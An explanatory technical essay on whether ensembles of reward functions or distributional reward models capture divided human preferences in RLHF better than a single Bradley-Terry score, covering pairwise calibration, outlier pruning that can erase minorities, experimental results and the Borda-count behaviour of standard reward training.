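# Do ensembles of reward models or distributional reward models represent plural values better than a single scalar reward?

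## How pairwise votes become a reward model, and what a faithful one would preserve

A reward model is trained on human preferences to score responses to prompts. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a group of methods for adjusting a language model toward the answers people prefer. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the basic procedure into three steps. The developer first trains a language model that can follow a user's questions, then collects human preferences and fits a reward model to them, and finally optimises the language model by sampling responses and rating them with the reward model. The reward model usually gives each response a single score, which is used for everyone.

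People disagree about responses, and a single number may hide what a minority wants. Some researchers propose replacing the single reward function with a weighted set of them, giving each response a distribution of scores, or tying rewards to known people or groups. Others hold that one number is enough if it predicts the votes well. Experiments can only partly settle who is right, because the answer also depends on what a reward model should preserve, and researchers don't all make the same assumption about that.

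### From votes to scores

Annotators usually compare responses rather than score them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes an influential way of collecting these comparisons. The developers hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine responses, and the developers split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine gave 36 comparisons. Other developers also ask annotators how strong their preference is. Lambert describes an eight-point scale from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, and notes that developers still reduced the answers to a binary signal before training.

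A small example can show most of what can go wrong when pairwise votes become a reward model. Suppose 70% of people rank three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 30% rank them C, B, A. Everybody puts B in the middle. If a large crowd votes on any two of the responses, the vote splits 70/30 in favour of the one that comes earlier in the alphabet.

The standard way to turn such votes into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of response A to a given prompt. The model holds that

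P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of about 0.85 gives 70%, and a gap of about 2.2 gives 90%. The gap is the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers A. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change it.

In practice, the scoring function r is a language model. The developer replaces the part that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs one number. Training lowers the average loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), over all recorded comparisons. For the example pair A and B, let d be the gap between their scores. Seventy votes in a hundred contribute −log σ(d) and thirty contribute −log σ(−d). The slope of the average loss is σ(d) − 0.7, which is zero exactly when the model predicts 70%.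 So for a single pair, the Bradley-Terry model recovers the vote share, including the 30% minority.

With three responses, no set of scores gives 70% on all three pairs. Gaps of 0.85 from A to B and from B to C add up to 1.7 from A to C, so the model predicts that 84% prefer A to C, but the actual figure is 70%. If the pairs count equally, the scores with the lowest loss are about 0.58, 0 and −0.58, which predict 64% for A over B, 64% for B over C and 76% for A over C. The model is slightly wrong on every pair because it assumes that preferences add up along one common scale, while the people in the example have two opposite scales.

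The formula can be read in two ways. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, describe the usual reading, in which there is one true reward, each annotator's label is a noisy measurement of it, and the 30% made a mistake. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) sets out another, in which the probability is the preference of the whole population, each annotator's label is a random draw from it, and the 30% want something else. The mathematics and the votes are the same under both readings, but only the second gives a developer a reason to keep the minority's share.

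### Hard and soft labels

When several annotators judge the same pair of responses, the developer can record their votes as a soft label or a hard label. A soft label is the fraction who preferred one response, while a hard label records the majority's choice but not the size of the majority. If 70% prefer response A, the soft label is 0.7 and the hard label is "A". Halpern and colleagues report that typical alignment datasets reduce soft labels to hard ones, and that several prominent systems were trained only on hard labels.

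*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reported significant disagreement even between labelers who understood the task similarly and were trying to be consistent. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found that taking the most common label from three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the researchers' judgement is the standard, voting removes error and the resulting hard labels are cleaner data.

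But when people really do differ, keeping only the majority's answer exaggerates their agreement, and adding annotators makes this worse. With a 70/30 split, a panel of three random annotators returns the majority's answer 78% of the time, a panel of five 84% and a panel of nine 90%. In the limit, every label on the pair is "A". The Bradley-Terry loss then has no minimum, because widening the gap between the two rewards always lowers it, and training pushes the predicted share toward 100%. Short training limits this effect (Lambert gives one pass through the data as the most common practice), but the target is still 100% instead of 70%.

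Reducing the votes on each pair to the majority choice before training discards the minority's votes. Binary data don't cause this loss by themselves, since a dataset with one person's vote on each of many similar pairs is also binary and still contains the minority in roughly its true proportion.

Halpern and colleagues give the average share on the majority side for four public datasets: 63% for MultiPref, 74% for HelpSteer2, 76% for PersonalLLM and 84% for Reddit TL;DR. The PersonalLLM figure measures disagreement between models, because models produced the scores. The 73% reported for InstructGPT is a different statistic, the rate at which labelers agreed with one another. Two random people from the 70/30 population would agree on a pair 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and a 73% agreement rate corresponds to a split of about 84/16 if all pairs split alike. A 70/30 split is therefore more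 divided than some of this data and less divided than the rest.

Lambert points out that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular models. A reward model can at best preserve the disagreement of the people who voted, and a few dozen screened contractors may not resemble the users. Lambert lists as an open question whether developers should treat disagreement among annotators as noise or as signal. Machine-generated preferences have also spread, although he says the leading laboratories still regard human preference data as a competitive asset.

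### Three kinds of reward model

A single scalar reward gives each response one number, meant to hold for everybody. These numbers imply one ranking of the responses. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, they also imply how votes would split between the two responses in each pair.

An ensemble here is a weighted set of reward functions, each with its own ranking of the responses. To predict the share of votes one response would win against another, we add up the weights of the functions that rank it higher. In the example, one function with weight 0.7 could rank the responses A, B, C, and another with weight 0.3 could rank them C, B, A. Engineers also use "ensemble" for several copies of one model whose scores they average to reduce error, but that averaging produces a single number again.

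A distributional reward model gives each response a distribution of scores, such as a mean and a variance. Suppose people in the example score their favourite response 1, the middle one 0 and their least favourite −1. Then A has mean 0.4 and variance 0.84, B has mean 0 and no variance, and C has mean −0.4 and variance 0.84. The variances show that A and C are divisive and B is uncontroversial, which a single scalar cannot show. But separate distributions do not record that the people who score A low also score C high. The vote share that the model predicts depends on the rule for comparing two distributions.

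Halpern and colleagues use the calibration error to measure how well predicted shares match actual ones. It is the squared difference between the predicted and actual share of annotators who prefer a response, averaged over pairs. The table shows this error for the example.

| Predictor | A over B | B over C | A over C | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only the winner | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.09 |
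| Always predicts 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.04 |
| Bradley-Terry scores, best fit | 64% | 64% | 76% | 0.0036 |
| Two opposed rankings, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 |

A model that outputs only a winner for each pair is off by 0.3 every time, a squared error of 0.09. No single reward function with this limit can do better, because picking the loser would raise the error to 0.7 squared, or 0.49. This single-model floor rises as opinion divides, from 0.01 for a 90/10 split to 0.16 for 60/40 and 0.25 for an even split. It applies only to models that output just a winner. A Bradley-Terry reward also assigns one number to each response, but its error in the example is 25 times smaller because the gaps between its rewards carry information that a ranking omits. The ensemble's perfect score is not very impressive either, because the example consists of exactly two rankings and the ensemble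 could contain both.

Small panels limit what experiments can measure. The vote share from four annotators can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so it can't match a true share of 70%. Halpern and colleagues prove that using a small panel adds the same amount to the expected error of every predictor, including a perfect one. For a pair that splits people 70/30, a panel of four adds 0.7 × 0.3 / 4, or about 0.05. A perfect model can therefore have a measured error well above zero, though the added error doesn't change which of two predictors has the lower expected error.

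### Two things called calibration

Calibration usually means something weaker than matching every vote. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) explain the ordinary notion with weather forecasts. It should rain on 30% of the days when a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Likewise, when a model predicts 70% for a set of pairs, 70% of the votes on those pairs should go the predicted way. Because this condition applies to the pool of pairs, errors within the pool can cancel. In an example from the paper, the forecast is 30% on two kinds of day, but the true frequencies of rain are 20% and 40%. The pooled frequency is still 30%, although the forecast is wrong for both kinds of day.

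A model can satisfy the pooled condition by making the same prediction for every pair. Suppose each pair in a dataset compares a newer system's response with an older one's. On half the pairs, 90% of people prefer the newer response, and on the other half, people split evenly, so the newer response gets 70% of the votes overall. A model that predicts 70% for every pair, without reading either response, is perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, but it is wrong by 20 points on every pair. It doesn't distinguish near-unanimity from an even split, a distinction that somebody worried about minorities would want to keep.

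The relation between the two notions is exact. Group together the pairs that receive the same prediction. The calibration error, as Halpern and colleagues define it, is then the sum of two parts:

1. the squared difference between the prediction and the group's average vote share, averaged over pairs;
2. the variance of the true vote shares within the group, averaged likewise.

Ordinary calibration makes the first part zero but doesn't change the variance. In the case of the newer and older systems, the variance of 0.04 is the whole error.

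So a report that a reward model is well calibrated may not show that it represents divided opinion. Thies and colleagues also tested reward models on RewardBench2, a benchmark in which the model must pick the best of four responses. They sorted predictions into bins and compared average confidence with average success. Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate, though the correlation was imperfect. This test measures whether a model's confidence tracks correctness, but not whether it reflects disagreement, because it compares predictions with a designated best response rather than with people's votes. Pairwise calibration, the property that Halpern and colleagues want from an ensemble, is more demanding because the share of reward models preferring a response must match the share of people who prefer it, on every pair.

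### What a faithful reward model would be faithful to

Developers use the reward model to train a policy, which is the language model treated as a distribution over responses. The policy produces a response, the reward model scores it, and an optimisation algorithm raises the probability of responses that score well. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the initial model. The InstructGPT developers did this to keep the policy from over-optimising an imperfect reward.

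In the example, A has the highest Bradley-Terry score, so a policy trained hard enough against these scores gives A to everybody. 30% of people then always get their last choice, even though the reward model was within six points of the true vote on every pair. Whether that reward model was faithful depends on which of three meanings of "faithful" one uses.

In one sense, a reward model is faithful if it reproduces vote shares. The calibration error measures this, and the Bradley-Terry scores do fairly well on it.

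Another is that it recovers the viewpoints people hold, in this case the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A. Matching the vote shares does not guarantee this. In a different population, 40% might rank A, B, C, while 15% hold each of the rankings A, C, B; B, A, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Every pair again splits 70/30, yet nobody ranks C, B, A. An ensemble built from the two opposed rankings would match this population's votes perfectly but wrongly attribute the ranking C, B, A to 30% of it. Thies and colleagues prove more generally that calibration on pairs does not imply calibration on full rankings.

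The remaining meaning is that the reward leads to a policy that serves minorities. For this, the rule that turns scores into responses matters as much as the scores. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews work showing that the usual preference-learning objectives implicitly apply a voting rule, most notably the Borda count, which ranks an option by its average performance against the others. In the example, A wins 70% of votes on average, B 50% and C 30%, so the common ranking is the majority's. One might prefer B, which is nobody's last choice, or want to give C to the people who like it, and the votes don't determine which choice is right.

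People in this debate often mean different things by representing plural values, so their positions look more opposed than they are. Halpern and colleagues aim to match vote shares and explicitly do not try to reconstruct hidden groups of annotators, so any ensemble that matches the votes will do. Someone who models known annotators or groups needs to link viewpoints to people, because even a perfect match to the pooled vote does not identify the users who want C. A defender of the single scalar reward may be right that it predicts shares well, but that does not show what the policy gives to the 30%.

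Serving a minority can mean different things. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a language model can be pluralistic. An Overton pluralistic model, named after the "Overton window" of opinions that a public finds acceptable, presents the whole range of reasonable answers. A steerable model faithfully adopts a specified perspective. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a reference population would. If A, B and C are all reasonable answers to a contested question, the Overton model presents all three. The steerable model gives C to a user who asks for the minority's perspective. The distributional model gives A in 70% of conversations and C in 30%, and never gives B, because B is nobody's first choice.

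Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that each approach has drawbacks. Presenting a range of views can create false balance, steering can reduce a group to a stereotype, and matching frequencies reproduces common opinions even when they are harmful. Matching frequencies also serves the minority less well than it may seem, since a person who ranks C first still receives A seven times in ten.

The three forms of pluralism require different things of a reward model. An ensemble of the two opposed rankings with equal weights has a calibration error of 0.04, no better than always predicting 50%. The wrong weights hardly matter for Overton or steerable pluralism, because both views are still there to present or select, but they are the whole problem for distributional pluralism. Distributional pluralism is the form closest to matching vote shares, though it describes the policy's answers, whereas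 calibration error concerns how a reward model compares two responses.

In their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) argue that each form therefore needs its own evidence, and that a claim of success must also name the people it refers to. In their example, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size choose a given option. A model that swaps the two groups' rates correctly predicts 50% overall but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

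## The case for an ensemble of reward functions

A single reward function has to put everyone's preferences on one scale, so in the 70/30 example it can't reproduce the split on all three pairs. An ensemble can keep the minority's ranking in its own reward function. Halpern and colleagues, who proposed this at NeurIPS 2025, argue that a developer can learn such an ensemble from pooled votes without knowing who cast them. They are wary of sorting annotators into groups first, because people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply and very small groups may supply too little data.

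### Pairwise calibration

Take a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂, and let p*(x, y₁, y₂) be the true share of annotators who prefer y₁. An ensemble consists of k reward functions r₁, …, rₖ with weights α₁, …, αₖ that add up to 1. Its predicted share is the total weight of the functions that score y₁ higher:

p̂(x, y₁, y₂) = Σⱼ αⱼ · 1[rⱼ(x, y₁) > rⱼ(x, y₂)],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Halpern and colleagues call the ensemble ε-pairwise calibrated if

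E[(p̂ − p*)²] ≤ ε.

The ensemble is perfectly calibrated when ε = 0. The average E is taken over prompts and pairs of responses generated by the base language model, so a response that the model rarely generates hardly affects the error, even if a minority would like that response best.

The two opposed rankings from the 70/30 example meet this standard because the formula gives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 for every pair.

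Micha's *Towards Pluralistic Alignment* gives a milder case. Two annotators rank the responses A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C, so two reward functions with weights 2/3 and 1/3 exactly match the vote shares for every pair. Bradley-Terry scores can also come arbitrarily close to these shares by placing A 0.69 above B and C far below both. The ensemble has an advantage only where preferences don't fit a common scale, as with the two opposed rankings.

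Micha also reports a theorem that counts against single rewards that score a response by a weighted sum of its features. If a developer fits the weights with the Bradley-Terry loss, then for some populations the fitted reward fails to rank one response above another even though every annotator prefers the first. The theorem covers a broad class of convex losses, so switching to another standard loss would not help. A perfectly calibrated ensemble can't make this mistake, because if every annotator prefers A to B, the predicted share preferring A must be 100%, and every member with nonzero weight must then rank A above B. An ensemble that is only approximately calibrated can still make it on an individual pair.

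The definition of pairwise calibration uses only the order of the scores and ignores the gaps between them. Halpern and colleagues justify this by what happens when each member trains its own policy. Let λ be the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy near the initial model. Given that an optimally trained policy produces one of the two responses, it produces y₁ with probability

σ((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/λ + log(π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂))),

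where π₀ is the initial model. As λ approaches zero, the policy always chooses the response with the higher score, and only the order matters. With a stronger penalty, calibrated rewards no longer give calibrated policies. Suppose λ = 1, the initial model finds A and B equally likely, and each member of the 0.7/0.3 ensemble puts a gap of 1 between them. The majority's policy then chooses A over B 73% of the time and the minority's policy 27% of the time, so the mixture chooses A 59% of the time instead of 70%. Halpern and colleagues accept this inaccuracy because the simpler definition is easier to analyse and to optimise.

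Older ensembles of reward models serve another purpose. In 2023 Coste and colleagues, and separately Eisenstein and colleagues, studied ensembles whose members differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes chance events in training such as the starting weights. The spread among these copies indicates how uncertain the model is about a response. If the copies learn from the hard label "A" on a pair that divides people 70/30, then with enough data they all prefer A. The predicted share is 100% and the calibration error is 0.09, however many copies the developer trains. On an unfamiliar prompt, the copies may disagree about a pair on which people would be unanimous. More data reduces the model's uncertainty but doesn't change how much people disagree.

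### Small ensembles exist, but perfect ones are hard to find

Giving each annotator a reward function would match every vote, but nobody observes these functions, and the ensemble would be as large as the population. For a single prompt with m responses, far fewer members are enough. We can write each ranking as a list of ones and zeros, with one entry for each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs of responses. The population's vote shares are then a weighted average of these lists. By Carathéodory's theorem, a result in geometry, such an average needs at most one more list than the number of entries. Ten responses have 3.6 million possible rankings, but 46 of them are always enough for perfect calibration.

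Finding those 46 is much harder. Halpern and colleagues prove that no algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated ensemble in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This holds even when there is only one prompt and the vote shares are known exactly. An algorithm that finds such ensembles could also be used to check whether a set of vote shares is possible. For example, it is impossible for 70% of people to prefer A to B, 70% to prefer B to C and 70% to prefer C to A. Each person's ranking can satisfy at most two of these preferences, so the shares can't add up to more than 200%, and these add up to 210%. The check is easy for three responses, but a fast check for any number of responses would also solve the NP-hard problem of ordering a network's nodes so that as few arrows as possible point backwards.

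The hardness result concerns exact calibration in the worst case. If the developer accepts a small error, the number of members needed doesn't depend on how many responses, prompts or annotators there are. Halpern and colleagues show that for any ε there is an ensemble of 1/(4ε) members, rounded up, with an error of at most ε. The proof works by random sampling:

1. Draw k annotators at random, allowing repeats, and give each one's own reward function a weight of 1/k.
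2. Take a pair on which a share p of the population prefers the first response. The number of drawn annotators who prefer it follows a binomial distribution, so the predicted share has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/k.
3. This variance is the expected squared error on the pair. It is at most 1/(4k), because p(1 − p) never exceeds 1/4.
4. The same limit holds for the average over all pairs. Since the error averages at most 1/(4k) over all possible draws, at least one draw has an error no higher than that.

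Five members are therefore enough for an error of 0.05, and 25 for an error of 0.01, or a typical miss of ten percentage points. The proof uses the annotators' true reward functions, so it shows that a small ensemble exists but not how a developer could build it.

An ensemble of random members also needs several of them before it improves on naming the winner. At a 70/30 split, the expected error is 0.21 with one random annotator, 0.105 with two and 0.07 with three, so the ensemble needs three to get below the single-model floor of 0.09. At a 90/10 split, the floor is 0.01 and the ensemble needs ten.

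The guarantee gives small minorities little security. If five annotators are drawn at random from a population split 90/10, there is a 59% chance that none of them come from the 10%. The resulting ensemble predicts 100% on pairs where the truth is 90%, an error of 0.01, well within the 0.05 the guarantee allows. Halpern and colleagues want small ensembles because a developer has to train and store every member, and because they think a few shared viewpoints carry less risk of echo chambers than a separate model for each user. But keeping the ensemble small can leave a small group without a model that represents it.

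A developer also needs to know whether a low error on a sample of votes carries over to the population. For this Halpern and colleagues prove a generalisation bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all ensembles of k members at once, the error measured on N independent pairs differs from its expected value by at most

√(2d′ ln(eN/d′)/N) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)), where d′ = 20(d + 1)k ln(2(d + 1)k).

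The expected value here is the true error plus the constant that small panels add. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the reward functions are. It is the largest number of pairs on which they can produce every possible pattern of choices. If each reward function is a weighted sum of ℓ features, d is at most ℓ.

Under the bound, the number of pairs needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of members and the flexibility of each, so small ensembles generalise better. But the bound is too loose to certify a result on a real dataset. Squared error can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below 1. With eight members, that takes about 50,000 pairs for ten features and more than eight million for 1,000 features. The largest dataset in the experiments has 263,256 pairs, and these aren't independent, since many share a prompt.

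### Pruning outliers can remove a minority

A calibrated ensemble may contain a reward function that endorses behaviour most people would reject. To find such members, Halpern and colleagues give each reward function a disagreement score Φ, the probability that it and a randomly chosen annotator prefer different responses on a randomly chosen pair. A reward function is an outlier if

Φ > β · Φ_min + γ,

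where Φ_min is the lowest score any reward function could achieve, and β and γ set the tolerance. Micha expresses the condition in the language of voting theory: no member's Kemeny score, which counts how often a ranking contradicts the voters on pairs, should be much worse than that of the best ranking.

For an ensemble with error ε and any β of at least 2, the pruning theorem sets γ = (β + 1)√ε. Outliers then hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the total weight, and the developer can build an ensemble without them whose error is at most (√ε + 1/(β − 1))². The proof first limits how much weight can lie far from the ensemble's own predictions. A reward function's average distance from the members equals its distance from the predicted shares, so by Markov's inequality only a small part of the weight can lie many times farther out than the best reward function does. The proof then limits how much removing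 members can increase the error. Removing members with a total weight of w and rescaling the others changes no predicted share by more than w, so the root mean squared error rises by at most w.

The theorem looks less reassuring when the outlier represents a minority. Suppose 90% of people hold one ranking and 10% hold its reverse, and a perfect ensemble has one member for each. The majority's reward function disagrees with a random annotator 10% of the time, which is the lowest possible score, and the minority's disagrees 90% of the time. At β = 8 the threshold is 0.8, so the minority's reward function is an outlier. Removing it makes the ensemble predict 100% where the true figure is 90%, which raises the error from 0 to 0.01, within the theorem's bound of 0.02. The pruned ensemble is still very accurate by this measure, even though no part of it represents the 10%.

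For a perfect ensemble of two opposed rankings, a minority of share q is an outlier when (1 − q)/q exceeds β. The table shows how large a minority can be and still count as an outlier.

| β | Minority is an outlier if smaller than | Error the theorem allows after pruning | Error if a minority of that size disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 1 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 11% | 0.020 | 0.012 |
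| 11 | 8% | 0.010 | 0.007 |

At β = 2, even the 30% in the running example are outliers, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee there because it allows the largest possible error.

Agreeing with everyone else most of the time doesn't help the minority. If the 10% reverse the majority's preference on only a tenth of the pairs, and all annotators agree on the rest, the two scores fall to 0.01 and 0.09. The ratio is still nine to one, so the minority's reward function is still an outlier at β = 8. Removing it now introduces an error of only 0.001.

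With an imperfect ensemble, the definition of an outlier becomes much more lenient, but the pruning procedure doesn't. At ε = 0.01 and β = 8, γ is 0.9, so the threshold is at least 0.9. In the 90/10 population it is 1.7, so no reward function can count as an outlier there. The procedure in the proof ranks members by their distance from the ensemble's predictions and removes the farthest, up to a total weight of 1/(β − 1), whether or not they meet the definition. It would still remove a minority member with a weight of 0.1.

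Pruning is optional, so a developer who wants to keep minority viewpoints can skip it. Halpern and colleagues also accept that on highly contested or sensitive questions, a neutral answer or a refusal may be better than mirroring the population. But the disagreement score measures only how unpopular a viewpoint is, so a harmless taste and a dangerous wish get the same score if equally few people share them. A developer who wants to exclude the dangerous wish needs a test for harm.

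### How the ensemble is trained

Searching for all the reward functions and weights at once would take too much computation. Halpern and colleagues instead use forward stagewise additive modelling, an established statistical technique that builds a prediction by adding one component at a time:

1. Start from a language model that has gone through supervised fine-tuning and train it as a reward model on the soft labels. The loss is the squared difference between the observed vote share and σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)).
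2. For each pair, compute the residual, which is the observed share minus the share the current ensemble predicts. At this step each member counts only through its ranking.
3. Train another reward function from the same starting point, with the residual as the target in place of the vote share.
4. Add it to the ensemble and choose all the weights afresh to minimise the squared error on the training data, leaving the earlier reward functions as they are.
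5. Repeat from step 2 until the ensemble has the planned number of members or the error on validation data stops falling.

In the 70/30 example, the first reward function ranks the responses A, B, C. On its own, it predicts 100% for A over B, so the residual is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. A sigmoid can't output a negative number, so the second reward function fits this residual best by strongly preferring B. The same happens on the other two pairs, so the second function ranks the responses C, B, A. The weights that minimise the error are then 0.7 and 0.3, which gives the perfect ensemble after two rounds.

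This result depends on which response the data list first. If B is listed first, the vote share is 0.3, the prediction is 0 and the residual is +0.3. The second reward function then has a target of 30% for B, so it scores A higher, as the first does. If each pair appears equally often in both orders, the two targets average to 20% for A, so the second function scores B higher, unlike the first, as intended. A developer who uses this loss should therefore include each pair in both orders.

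Training on residuals also affects how the members can be interpreted. Halpern and colleagues describe each reward function as a coherent viewpoint, and each one does rank the responses to any single prompt consistently. But later members are trained to correct the errors of earlier ones, and the procedure doesn't tie them to any person or group. Across prompts, a later member may therefore favor the responses preferred by one set of people on politics and by a different set on cooking.

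### What the experiments found

Halpern and colleagues trained eight reward functions on each of four public datasets, starting from Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta. They write in the method section that they froze everything except the new output layer, but report in the training appendix that they fine-tuned all the parameters. This matters for the generalisation bound because a fully trained network is far more flexible than a weighted sum of fixed features.

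| Dataset | Pairs | Average votes per pair | Average majority | Single-model floor lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% | 0.14 and 0.19 |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% | 0.06 and 0.12 |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | 0.07 and 0.13 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% | 0.03 and 0.08 |

The ranges in the last column depend only on the average majority. The floor is the mean of the squared minority share, so it must lie between the square of the mean minority share and half the mean minority share. The floor on the held-out prompts may fall slightly outside these ranges.

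The votes come from different sources. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two domain experts judged each pair of responses. In HelpSteer2, annotators rated the helpfulness of each response separately, and Halpern and colleagues turned the ratings into votes. Reddit TL;DR consists of comparisons between summaries of posts, and Halpern and colleagues kept only the small part in which at least two people had judged the same comparison.

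PersonalLLM's ten annotators are reward models. Each has a reward function and a perfect ensemble of ten members exists, so the dataset meets the theory's central assumption by construction. Experiments on it can test whether the training procedure approximates a known mixture of reward functions at scale, but they are not evidence that people's preferences have this form.

Two of the dataset figures look odd. HelpSteer2 has 11,000 prompts with two responses each, which makes at most 11,000 pairs, so the 21,000 figure may be a count of responses. On MultiPref, the average majority of 63% is below the 69% expected if four annotators voted at random. This may be due to how ties were handled, for instance if annotators who saw no difference were included in the total but counted for neither side. In that case, the soft labels would exaggerate how divided people were.

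On all four datasets, an ensemble of two to four members had a lower calibration error on held-out prompts than the single-model floor. The gains tapered off at about six members. Such diminishing returns are expected from the sampling theorem, since its guarantee of 1/(4k) falls by 0.125 between one member and two but only by 0.01 between six and eight.

In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh also describe the result as an improvement over "a single deterministic reward model". That baseline excludes a Bradley-Terry reward that predicts preference shares. On MultiPref, even two opposite rankings with equal weights, which always predict 50%, would fall 0.12 below the floor.

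Halpern and colleagues also tested whether the members differ from one another. For each of 50 prompts, they generated 100 responses and had every reward function rank them. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of response pairs on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, unrelated rankings about 0 and reversed rankings −1. The means in the table are simple averages over all pairs of members.

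| Dataset | Lowest τ | Mean τ | Highest τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | −0.33 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| PersonalLLM (seven members) | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| HelpSteer2 | −0.06 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Most members agree more often than not. A τ of 0.40 means that two members order 70% of pairs the same way. The strongest opposition is on MultiPref, where the second member correlates negatively with six of the seven others. This fits the training procedure, in which the second member learns to offset the first. On the same dataset, the fifth, seventh and eighth members have correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 with one another, so their rankings are partly redundant.

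Low correlations are weak evidence that the members represent different human viewpoints, because reward functions that had learned nothing would also have a τ near zero. The prompts for the first three datasets came from PRISM, a collection that covers values and controversial topics, so some of the differences may reflect how the models extrapolate beyond their training data. An ensemble whose members differ only in random seed would have been a useful comparison, because it would show how much variation arises without any human disagreement.

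The members' top-ranked responses differ mostly in tone and emphasis. Halpern and colleagues show the top choices of five members for three prompts, which they selected to illustrate this. For a question about whether the Bible is based on facts, all five top choices were cautious and neutral. One stressed spiritual guidance, another the difference between scripture and a history book, and a third was a single short sentence. For a question about the most difficult sport, the first and fifth members had the same top choice. One language model wrote all the candidate responses, so opposed values may have had little chance to appear. Halpern and colleagues regard the absence of contradictory extremes as a good sign, but someone worried about minorities might take it as a reason to doubt that the ensemble represents their values.

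They report no results for any minority group. The procedure doesn't use annotators' identities, and the calibration error averages over all pairs, so the experiments can't show whose votes the ensemble predicts well. In the 90/10 population, an ensemble that ignored the 10% would have an error of 0.01, below the lowest possible floor on any of the four datasets.

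## The case for a distribution of scores on each response

A single reward model can represent disagreement, without training several, if it outputs a distribution of scores for each response. The more people disagree about a response, the wider the distribution. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proposed such models in *Distributional Preference Learning*, after working out how a single score behaves when people's choices depend on something the model can't observe.

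### Hidden context and the Borda count

Hidden context is anything that affects an annotator's judgment but isn't in the reward model's input, which is only a prompt and a response. The obvious example is the annotator's identity. Other examples are a momentary lapse of attention or a change in the instructions halfway through data collection.

"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" gives the example of a company that builds a chatbot to help high school students apply to college, and asks its customers which answers they prefer. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read about something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. The majority benefits a little, but low-income students lose information they need to afford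 college. Suppose that mentioning the grant is worth 10 points to the 20% of students with low incomes and takes 1 point from everyone else. Mentioning it would then benefit students by 1.2 points on average, but 80% of them would prefer an answer that leaves it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average share of votes that a response wins against the others. They assume unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a model free to give any response any score. The argument is short:

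1. At the lowest loss, the total of a response's predicted vote shares against the others equals the total of its actual shares. If the predicted total were too low, raising the response's score would reduce the loss.
2. Add one half to both totals, as if the response also competed against itself. The predicted total for a response with score s is then the sum of σ(s − r(c)) over all responses c. This is the same function of s for every response, and it rises with s.
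3. A response therefore has a higher score than another exactly when its actual total is higher, which means that its Borda count is higher.

The Borda count can rank responses differently from average utility even when, in every pair, the majority prefers the response with the higher average utility. The table shows an example from the paper's appendix with three responses, D, E and F.

| Response | Utility to 60% of people | Utility to 30% | Utility to 10% | Average utility | Average vote share against the others |
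|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| E | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% |
| F | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 25% |

D beats both E and F by 60 to 40 and has by far the highest average utility. But E beats F by 90 to 10, which gives E the highest Borda count. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 1.03 for D, 1.17 for E and 0 for F. These scores predict that 46% of people prefer D to E, but 60% actually do.

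The Borda count differs from average utility because it replaces each person's utility for a response with the response's percentile in that person's ranking, so strong preferences count no more than mild ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't think this is always wrong, since a system that gave full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also show that the two methods rank responses the same way if hidden context adds independent random noise from the same distribution to each response's utility.

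No other method of learning from votes would always recover average utility. Suppose half of people value a response 3 points above the alternative and half value it 1 point below. The vote is even, and the average difference is +1. If the first half instead valued it 1 point above and the second half 3 points below, the vote would still be even, but the average would be −1.

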